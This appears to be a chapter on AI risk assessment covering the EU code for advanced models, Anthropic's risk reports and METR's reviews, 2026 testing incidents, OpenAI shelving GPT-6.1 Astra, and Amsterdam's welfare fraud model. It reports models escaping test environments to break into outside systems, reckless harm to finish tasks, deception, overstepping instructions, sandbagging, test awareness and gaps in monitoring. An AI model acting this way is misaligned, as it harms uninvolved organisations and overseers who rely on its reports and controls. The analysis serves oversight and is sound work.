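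Suppose a company in Lyon develops a model that is good at writing software and may therefore also be good at breaking into it. With invented details, the cyberattack part of its Model Report might look like this:

| Part of the report | What it must contain | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model description | Design, training, abilities, versions, expected uses and the rules the model should follow | Two versions; the one for approved security firms has weaker filters |
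| Reasons for proceeding | Why the risk is acceptable, with what safety margin, and what would undermine this reasoning | The model rarely breaks into our test network; we will reconsider if it succeeds in more than 10% of attempts |
| Risk identification and analysis | Scenarios, assumptions, and estimates of probability and severity | Criminals with little training use the model to attack mid-sized firms |
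| Evaluation results | All relevant results, with the methods and scoring | 14 successes in 200 attempts, without safeguards |
| Safeguards | Every measure and its limitations | A filter blocks 90% of requests for help with attacks, but is weaker in Polish |
| Outsiders' reports | Available reports by independent evaluators and security reviewers | A security laboratory's full report, with the reasons for choosing it |
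| Changes in the risk landscape | Developments that could affect how the company or others manage systemic risk | A new training method makes the model's written reasoning harder to follow |

The second row contains a requirement that is unusual among the assessments described so far. The company must write down in advance the conditions that would prove it wrong, and must update the report if any of them occurs.

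The company must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself. Five samples will probably miss a rare failure. If the model does something dangerous in 1 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one of the five samples shows it is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 percent. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the company must add any individual records that matter for understanding a risk.

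The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions, but doesn't have to approve it before the model goes on sale. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version first. The code requires companies to publish at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Some developers publish more, such as Anthropic with its risk reports.

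### Tests and red-teaming

In July 2025, CSET described the chapter as the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. The chapter lists red-teaming as one possible evaluation method, alongside benchmarks, uplift studies and simulations, so a company could measure its model's capabilities in other ways. But the company must include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, and it must test its safeguards "under adversarial pressure", for example with jailbreaks. In practice, these requirements make some red-teaming compulsory, unlike the laws in the earlier cases.

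Testers must make a serious effort to bring out the model's full abilities, which the code calls elicitation. They must match the skill of the attackers in the company's scenarios and the tools that real users will have. For example, a model might break into a network in 1 percent of attempts when a tester only asks it to, but in 7 percent when the tester also gives it a command line, better instructions and more time. Reporting only the first figure would understate the risk. Testers must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it could.

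Safeguards need the most testing where the company relies on them most. A weak filter would matter little if the Lyon model could not break into networks without it. But if the filter is the main reason the company considers the risk acceptable, testers have to attack it thoroughly and consider whether it will still work in a few months.

The evaluation team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. Examples of suitable qualifications are a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. The company must give the team enough time, computing power and engineering support, and appropriate access to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods, which helps prevent companies from rushing the tests just before launch.

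Independent outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is at least as safe as a suitable reference model or the company can't find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it may still release the model. This exception is understandable, since few people can test for both biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the code would be safer if it specified how much larger the safety margin had to be.

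After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, again including a version with few safeguards. It generally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Outsiders can therefore find mistakes in the Model Report even if they never see it.

### From test results to a release decision

For each risk, the company has to estimate how likely harm is and how severe it would be. The test results are one input. Others include past incidents, expert interviews and what competing models can do.

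In the Lyon example, the model broke into the test network in 14 of 200 attempts without safeguards, or 7 percent. Suppose inexperienced criminals try to break into 1,000 mid-sized firms a year, and without the model they succeed in 2 percent of cases, or 20. With its full help they would succeed in 70, so the model would add 50 break-ins. If each costs €500,000, the estimates are:

| Situation | Attempts with the model's help | Added break-ins a year | Added damage |
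|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 1,000 | 50 | €25 million |
| Filter blocks 90% of attempts to use the model | 100 | 5 | €2.5 million |
| A published trick cuts this to 50% | 500 | 25 | €12.5 million |

Model Reports must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model's abilities fully brought out, as the first two rows do. This comparison shows how much the filter lowers the risk. The estimate also assumes that the test network resembles real ones. If real firms have better defences, the model might cause far fewer additional break-ins than estimated.

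The code does not require numbers like these. A company may write "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high" instead. For risks with little historical data, such as loss of control, a company may be more honest using words than inventing a percentage. But a break-in at any one firm could count as "unlikely" whether there are 5 added break-ins a year or 50, and a reader could not tell which.

The company then compares the risk with limits it has set in a separate document, its Safety and Security Framework. For each of the four main risks, the framework must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The company must also add a safety margin to allow for mistakes in testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), published by the evaluation organisation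 METR, is a sample framework that draws mainly on the chapter.

The Lyon company might set a tier at a 20 percent success rate on the test network, with a margin that requires it to stop at 10 percent. Its result of 7 percent is below both. But with only 200 attempts, the 95 percent interval runs from about 4 to 11 percent, so the true rate could be above 10 percent. The code doesn't specify which end of the interval to use. If the company made 800 attempts with the same success rate, the interval would narrow to about 5 to 9 percent, and both ends would be below 10 percent.

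If the risk is unacceptable, the company cannot proceed as planned. It could restrict sales to approved security firms or strengthen the filter, and would then have to repeat the assessment.

The main weakness of this procedure is that the company chooses both the tiers and the margin. It also does not have to confirm its framework until two weeks before release, when it may already know most of the test results. It could still raise the tier from 20 to 40 percent at that point, as long as it justified the change in a log and gave the AI Office the new version within five business days.

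Signatories must also make someone in senior management who is not in charge of research or products responsible for monitoring risk, or divide these responsibilities in another suitable way. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this division as the point in this part of the code that most needs clarification.

### Comparison with a reference model

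A company that releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has already assessed would gain little from repeating every test. The code therefore lets it compare the new model with a "safe reference model". The older model qualifies if:

- it went on the market before the chapter's publication, or has been through the full risk assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report;
- the company knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards;
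- there is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, the model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and no known difference is likely to increase the risk materially. The company makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model could meet the standard on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

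If the model passes the comparison for a particular risk, the company can skip independent evaluation of that risk before release and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the model passes for every identified risk, the company also doesn't need to update the Model Report every six months. The company still has to write the first report and justify the comparison in it.

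This works well for a smaller model with no new abilities. It is less reliable when models improve quickly, because old and new models may get similar scores on lightweight benchmarks. Suppose the Lyon company's old and new models both score 97 percent on a computer security quiz, but the new one can work on its own for twelve hours and breaks into the test network in 18 percent of attempts instead of 7. The company should notice that working longer could make the model more dangerous, but it would not learn this from the quiz.

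Small increases can add up when a company compares each model only with the previous one. The company may disregard a minor gain in ability that does not materially increase the risk, and a test with 200 attempts can't reliably detect a rise of one percentage point. If ten successive models each improved by one point, the success rate would rise from 7 to 17 percent, though no single comparison would show a clear difference. The code does not clearly prevent a company from using each new model as the reference for the next. Comparing every model with the first fully tested one would avoid this problem.

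A reference model can also lose its status, for example if criminals find a way to use it in a major attack. The company then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped, and six months may be most of the new model's commercial life. The incident could require an earlier update to the Model Report, but only if the company accepts that the incident undermined the original reasoning.

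### Update rules

A company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. These grounds include material changes in the model's abilities or use, serious incidents and near misses, and new evidence that earlier tests were misleading. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. In other cases, it must finish the assessment within a "reasonable amount of time".

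At least every six months, a company must also send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models on the market, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it passes the comparison with a reference model on every risk.

Suppose the Lyon company releases its model in January, without a web browser or command line. The rules would apply to later events as follows:

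| Event | Update needed? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The company adds a calculator | Probably not | None |
| The company adds a browser and a command line | Yes, if they materially increase what the model can do | Before the tools go live |
| A large customer connects the model to its own hacking tools | Yes, if this materially changes the risk | A reasonable time after the company learns of it |
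| Researchers publish a trick that defeats the filter | Yes, if the company relied on the filter | A reasonable time after the company learns of it |
| The company makes several small improvements | Yes, even if none of them matters much alone | Six months after the last report |

For the second event, the company would rerun its network test with the new tools. If the model now succeeds in 36 of 200 attempts, its 18 percent success rate is above the 10 percent margin, and the company can't release the tools as planned. It might limit them to approved customers or stop the model from contacting unfamiliar computers, then test again.

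The company could have avoided some of this work by testing the model with a browser and command line from the start. The code requires testers to take into account tools that the company plans or is considering. A company with ambitious plans should therefore do more initial testing, and its first report would stay valid for longer.

These rules are stricter than the Canadian, Californian and EU deployer rules. A newly published attack can trigger an update even if the company has changed nothing, whereas the other rules are unclear on this or leave it to the organisation. The company still decides whether a change is "material", but the six-month deadline limits the damage if it repeatedly decides that small changes are not.

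### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, order companies to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can also be liable for giving incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if the discussions are not enough.

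The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to test models and reduce risks. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, which the Commission did not name. Cornelißen writes that most of these companies were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, so a request did not necessarily mean that the office suspected a violation.

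OpenAI and Anthropic later received requests about specific incidents, after both disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which it considered insufficient. The Office's questions to developers of the most advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

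*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked the two companies for more details, including how they had changed their risk assessments in response. By 6 December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it was still assessing the companies' replies.

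The companies may have a legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research. OpenAI said an internal model that it had never released was mainly responsible for its break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the relevant duties apply once a model is on the market. Stanciuc's account includes the opposing view that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

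The code partly closes this gap, since signatories agree to assess risks throughout development. But they only have to send the AI Office a Model Report when they put a model on the market. The Lyon company could use a more dangerous model internally for a year without writing a report.

### Criticism from companies and civil society

Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it holds back innovation and that Europe is taking "the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Other businesses have complained that EU digital rules in general are too burdensome. According to IAPP, the Commission replies that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance another way.

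Writing a Model Report probably costs little compared with developing such a model, and smaller companies may include less detail. Delay is a more serious concern. If the Lyon company wanted to add a powerful new tool every month, and each needed 20 business days of testing, its evaluators would be testing almost constantly. Reusing earlier results that still apply would help, but less for the tools that change the risk most.

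Civil society groups worry more about weak checks on the companies. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other organisations argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results and how much computing power a company used. The code provides some checks through outside evaluators and random samples, but the company usually selects the evaluators and supplies the samples.

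According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can run its own tests if a company's information is insufficient or the act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. Its capacity to do so is limited. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect. The EU's cybersecurity agency has also been testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

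Verification would not reveal incidents that a company has missed. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and posted about 18,000 messages to one another over two months. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and OpenAI eventually sent the Commission an incident report. A company can be required to update its Model Report after a near miss, but only if someone notices the near miss.

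## Anthropic's risk report and METR's outside review

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, regularly publishes a report on whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. The August 2026 edition rates the risk from misalignment as "low" for the models the company had on 15 July. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims or uses methods that its developers did not intend. In October, the evaluation organisation METR reviewed this part of the report and agreed with the rating, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It had much less confidence in Anthropic's alignment tests and safeguards.

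Under the EU code, a developer sends its Model Report to the AI Office and may publish only a summary. Anthropic publishes its full risk report except for redacted passages, so outsiders can follow more of the argument.

### What the policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, requires the company to publish the risk report. The policy addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning the most severe harms AI could cause, such as threats to humanity's existence. It would not cover a chatbot that gives thousands of people wrong advice about housing benefit.

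Anthropic (2026) introduced the reports in February with version 3.0 of the policy. The previous version had committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace. The reports matter more as a result, because they are where the company has to justify going ahead. Each one must cover:

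- the threats Anthropic assesses, and how it chose them;
- test results and other evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour;
- the safeguards in place and how well they work;
- the risk that remains for each threat;
- whether the benefits justify the risks;
- noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report.

A report covers every publicly released model, as well as internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, through misalignment or by automating research. The August edition therefore includes Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The EU code does not require a Model Report for models kept inside the company.

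Anthropic has to state the risk in absolute terms. It may add that competitors' models would pose much the same risk anyway, but if this comparison plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the report needs approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as the chief executive. For one of its biological and chemical weapons thresholds, the policy suggests a different comparison, with what a well-funded team could do using only the best AI models of 2023. Because that date is fixed, this baseline avoids the problem of many small increases that each look harmless compared with the last release.

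New reports are due every three to six months, whether or not Anthropic has released a model. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than one-off assessments at release. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

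### Following the misalignment rating back to its evidence

The policy's main concern about misalignment is sabotage inside an AI company. A model that does much of the company's work could influence how engineers train its successors, or distort the evidence they use to judge whether a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its low rating with eight claims, which fall into four groups:

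| Kind of argument | What Anthropic claims | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Models probably lack strong abilities to act unnoticed | Hidden abilities, or a sudden jump in a larger model |
| Alignment | Known misalignment would do little harm, and severe unknown misalignment is either very unlikely or limited in its expected harm | Models may recognise tests, or misbehave only in situations nobody tested |
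| Safeguards | Monitoring and other controls would probably prevent most catastrophic harm | A capable model may find gaps in the controls |
| Scope | The list of threats is sufficient, and the risk of someone deliberately building in misalignment is low | An overlooked threat |

Tests matter most for the alignment claims. Anthropic draws on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to produce misalignment, how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment of those models. It judges severe, pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each argument alone, and "very unlikely" based on all of them together.

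That step is reasonable if the arguments have different weaknesses. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that each of two tests would miss it half the time but never flag a safe model. If the tests fail independently, passing both lowers the chance to about 6 percent. But if a model that recognises one test always recognises the other, the second test adds nothing, and the chance stays at the roughly 11 percent left after the first. METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about this problem when it reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, warning that the model's awareness of being tested could weaken the results.

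The argument from the training process also has weak points. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several lapses covered in the August edition, including a production run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these lapses, but they make it harder to infer from the training process that a model behaves well.

The red-team evidence mostly concerns the safeguards. According to METR, one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic also had a red team test its monitoring. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of the Claude Mythos Preview model, originally did not make clear that this team had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. Readers could easily have taken the result as evidence about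 the whole system, and Anthropic corrected the text in April.

### Why an argument from limited capability expires

An argument from capability is that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Under the policy, the case for safety may "rely heavily on capability limitations" when a risk is "merely plausible". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects to also need evidence from monitoring, restricted access and the model's behaviour.

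As an invented example, suppose serious sabotage would take 40 hours of undetected work and the current model can manage 10. If the time the model can manage doubles every six months, the argument holds for a year. If it doubles every three months, the argument holds for six months, the longest permitted gap between risk reports. The faster pace may be more realistic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

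The other arguments also need checking for each new model, because a monitor that catches a clumsy model may miss a skilful one, and new training can change a model's behaviour. A stronger model directly removes the premise that the model is too weak, but it does not automatically defeat these other arguments. Anthropic recognised this in a 2025 pilot report by extending its conclusion only to future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

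The remaining margin is also becoming harder to measure. A test is saturated when models pass nearly all of it, so it no longer shows the limits of what they can do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's reading, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research are saturated. In June, METR described agents that could re-create complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks. A developer can no longer point to short, simple tasks as the limit of agents' abilities, though this doesn't mean agents could sabotage a company unnoticed.

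### METR's findings

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, without the wider access that Anthropic has since promised outside evaluators. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage, though it made no redactions.

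Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The last point is the most damaging, because an assessment that would probably give a low rating to both a safe model and a dangerous one provides little evidence about which one the company has. The reviewers could still agree with the rating because they had a separate reason to think the models couldn't do enough harm. Once that reason no longer applies, the same methods would leave Anthropic with a much weaker case.

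Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The overall rating did not change because it did not depend mainly on monitoring, but someone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much.

METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, shows a similar gap. METR had far more access for this review, including extensive non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026),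 Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup in the private version and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of Anthropic's indicators.

Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence behind METR's own conclusions either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the November review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern for a company that also wants AI progress to slow down, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

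### Anthropic's response and METR's independence

Anthropic commented on the October review before publication. In response, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to the wording and method but kept all their conclusions. Anthropic's policy partly answers their main criticism because it allows a case based largely on limited capability while the risk is only plausible. The company can therefore defend the low rating while accepting that its other evidence is not yet conclusive, but this does not address the concern that its methods might miss a higher risk.

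In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR more access, which would be ongoing and similar to that of employees. METR expects different terms for its future reviews.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that this will be enough, arguing that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Anthropic's policy bars people with close personal relationships at the company from its formal external reviews, but Gyges thinks METR would not meet the standard for financial auditors.

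Close ties could have made METR too willing to accept a low rating, but they are a poor explanation for why it called the evidence far from adequate. That criticism is therefore harder to dismiss.

A full external review is required only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and the public report has significant redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, in public or in private. But the usual trigger depends on Anthropic's own assessment of its research speed, one of the points on which the public and private versions of the report differed.

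### When the test harms outsiders

Between July and September 2026, developers and testers disclosed that several tests of AI models' hacking abilities had affected organisations that had not agreed to take part:

| Test | How models reached outside systems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity evaluations for Anthropic | A misconfiguration connected them to the internet | Four incidents of unauthorised access |
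| UK AI Security Institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 | Testers had deliberately allowed internet access | Effects on real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs |
| OpenAI's internal testing | They escaped the test environment | A break-in at the AI company Hugging Face |

Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. The company notified everyone affected.

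The testers ran Anthropic's models without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard when measuring a model's full abilities but also makes the test more dangerous. OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If so, an accurate assessment of the public product could still have missed this harm, because the people at risk were exposed to a different version of the system.

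A test therefore needs its own impact assessment. It should list outside organisations among those affected, describe what would happen if the isolation failed, and identify who watches the runs and can stop them. Telling a model in writing that nothing is real should not count as a safeguard. Some of the testers have since changed their practices. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK institute no longer routinely allows internet access in its cyber tests. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has isolated its test environments further and deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the break-in.

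It is much less clear how often tests cause such harm. The UK figure is about one run in five. Anthropic found its first three incidents in roughly 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, or one incident per 47,000 transcripts. In the UK test, one model attempted a demanding challenge with working internet access, while many of the 141,000 transcripts may have come from models that never went online. Anthropic's first search also missed a case. Neither figure is a general rate, so anyone planning a new test would have to estimate the risk for their own setup.

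### Incidents that should reopen an assessment

After the first three incidents, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration best explained them and that they were not evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company later retreated from this position. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

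The explanation determines how much of an assessment has to change. If the only cause was a badly configured test, Anthropic could fix the test and keep its view of the models. If the models are reckless, the finding also applies when customers give them access to real systems. The UK case supports the second explanation, because its testers had allowed internet access on purpose, so a misconfiguration cannot explain what the model did with it.

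By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents as one reason. The rating had been "very low" in February and "very low, but higher than for previous models" in April. In June, Anthropic corrected a system card that had mistakenly called the risk "low".

But the fourth incident came to light only in August, while staff were assembling transcripts for METR. The break-in had happened in January, so the February report had rated the risk "very low" without taking it into account. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

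Finding all four is encouraging but weak evidence that the search was complete. A search that misses one incident in five would still find four out of four about 41 percent of the time. Using Claude as the reviewer adds uncertainty, since it might overlook the kind of reasoning that misled other Claude models.

Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had been off for these chats for eleven months. When Anthropic disclosed this in August, it also downgraded its February verdict on the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The models and the threat had not changed, but the February assessment had described protections that were partly missing.

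Under Anthropic's policy, a more capable model can trigger an analysis between regular reports, but an incident or a failed safeguard does not. Anthropic will generally report changes to its safeguards in the next regular report. The company published separate analyses of the 2026 incidents anyway. The EU code can require a developer to update its Model Report after such an incident or failure. Anthropic could close this gap by adding a similar trigger to its policy.

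### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by announcing on 18 August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called this a positive sign and argued developers should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautions that market pressure could affect how long such efforts last.

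Test findings led to different outcomes in OpenAI's next two decisions. On 3 September, it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its safety framework. At this level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company responded by strengthening its protections against harmful use before the release.

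Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and showed high levels of deception. It also went beyond what users had asked for without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, adds that the company had expected a major improvement in tasks done without human help. Such behaviour would matter most in those tasks, because a user who isn't approving each step may not notice that the model has overstepped its instructions until the damage is done.

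Filters against misuse would not solve this problem, because the user may have asked for something harmless. OpenAI would have had to limit the model's independence, retrain it or withhold it. The decision is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a release, even of a commercially attractive model, but weaker evidence of how OpenAI decides what is acceptable. Jain's description does not give the rate of deception, the corresponding rate for GPT-6 Astra or the highest rate OpenAI would have accepted, so an outsider cannot tell how far the model fell short.

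Anthropic's Model 2 is also unreleased, but the risk report covers it because employees can use models that customers can't. According to Ray, Jain made a similar point about GPT-6.1 Astra, saying OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as after release. Cancelling the launch protects customers, but an impact assessment would still have to cover what the model can reach inside OpenAI, including the systems engineers use to train and test the next model.

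## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Amsterdam's Smart Check model picked out welfare applications for the city's investigators. The city tested the model for bias, changed it when the results were bad, and got approval from several reviewers. It then ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications and stopped using it because the results were biased again, this time against different people. OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, but did so before customers could use it.

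Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in June 2025. The main article, Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), tells the story through the people involved, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives most of the figures. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote the tests, and city staff ran them and returned the totals.

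### How Smart Check worked

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to an investigator. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and visit the applicant's home. An investigation may delay payments. According to a city policy adviser, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first check. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the result. It used 15 inputs, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality or age. Any application with a risk score above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. There, one employee checked whether it needed investigation and another investigated it. A third employee, from the income department,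 made the final decision.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the aim was more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, since anyone who is overpaid has to return the excess. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

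### Assessments before launch

The city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a DPIA, a human rights and algorithms assessment (IAMA, from its Dutch initials), an AI impact assessment and a security scan. These were partly voluntary, but from December 2027 the EU will require public bodies to assess how such systems affect fundamental rights. According to the entry, the analyses identified the residual risks, but it doesn't list them.

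The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Red-teamers could have tested whether applicants could lower their scores by leaving out information, but the city's main worry was unequal treatment, which has to be tested by comparing groups.

### What welfare recipients objected to

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on welfare policy. City staff presented Smart Check to it in the autumn of 2021. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected fundamental rights and should stop. According to the city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam, it had three main objections:

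- variables such as year of birth would build discrimination into the model;
- processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate;
- the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 percent. The city could answer that this figure understated the model's benefit because it was also looking for honest mistakes that lead to debt. To support that answer, the city would need to estimate how many people it would help by using the model and how many it would investigate without cause.

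In response, the city removed age and other variables and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, but it did not stop the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the whole council was never going to support the idea because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. That may be true of some members, but it doesn't resolve the point about proportionality. The city's later guidance, openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, describes the members as expert stakeholders and acknowledges that some decisions will not follow citizens' advice.

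Elected politicians had even less influence. They learned of the project in March 2023, the month in which the pilot was due to start.

### Choosing what to equalise

The city had to decide what it meant for the model to treat groups equally. Lighthouse calculated four common measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
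| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the four measures. The exception was the false discovery rate, which was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

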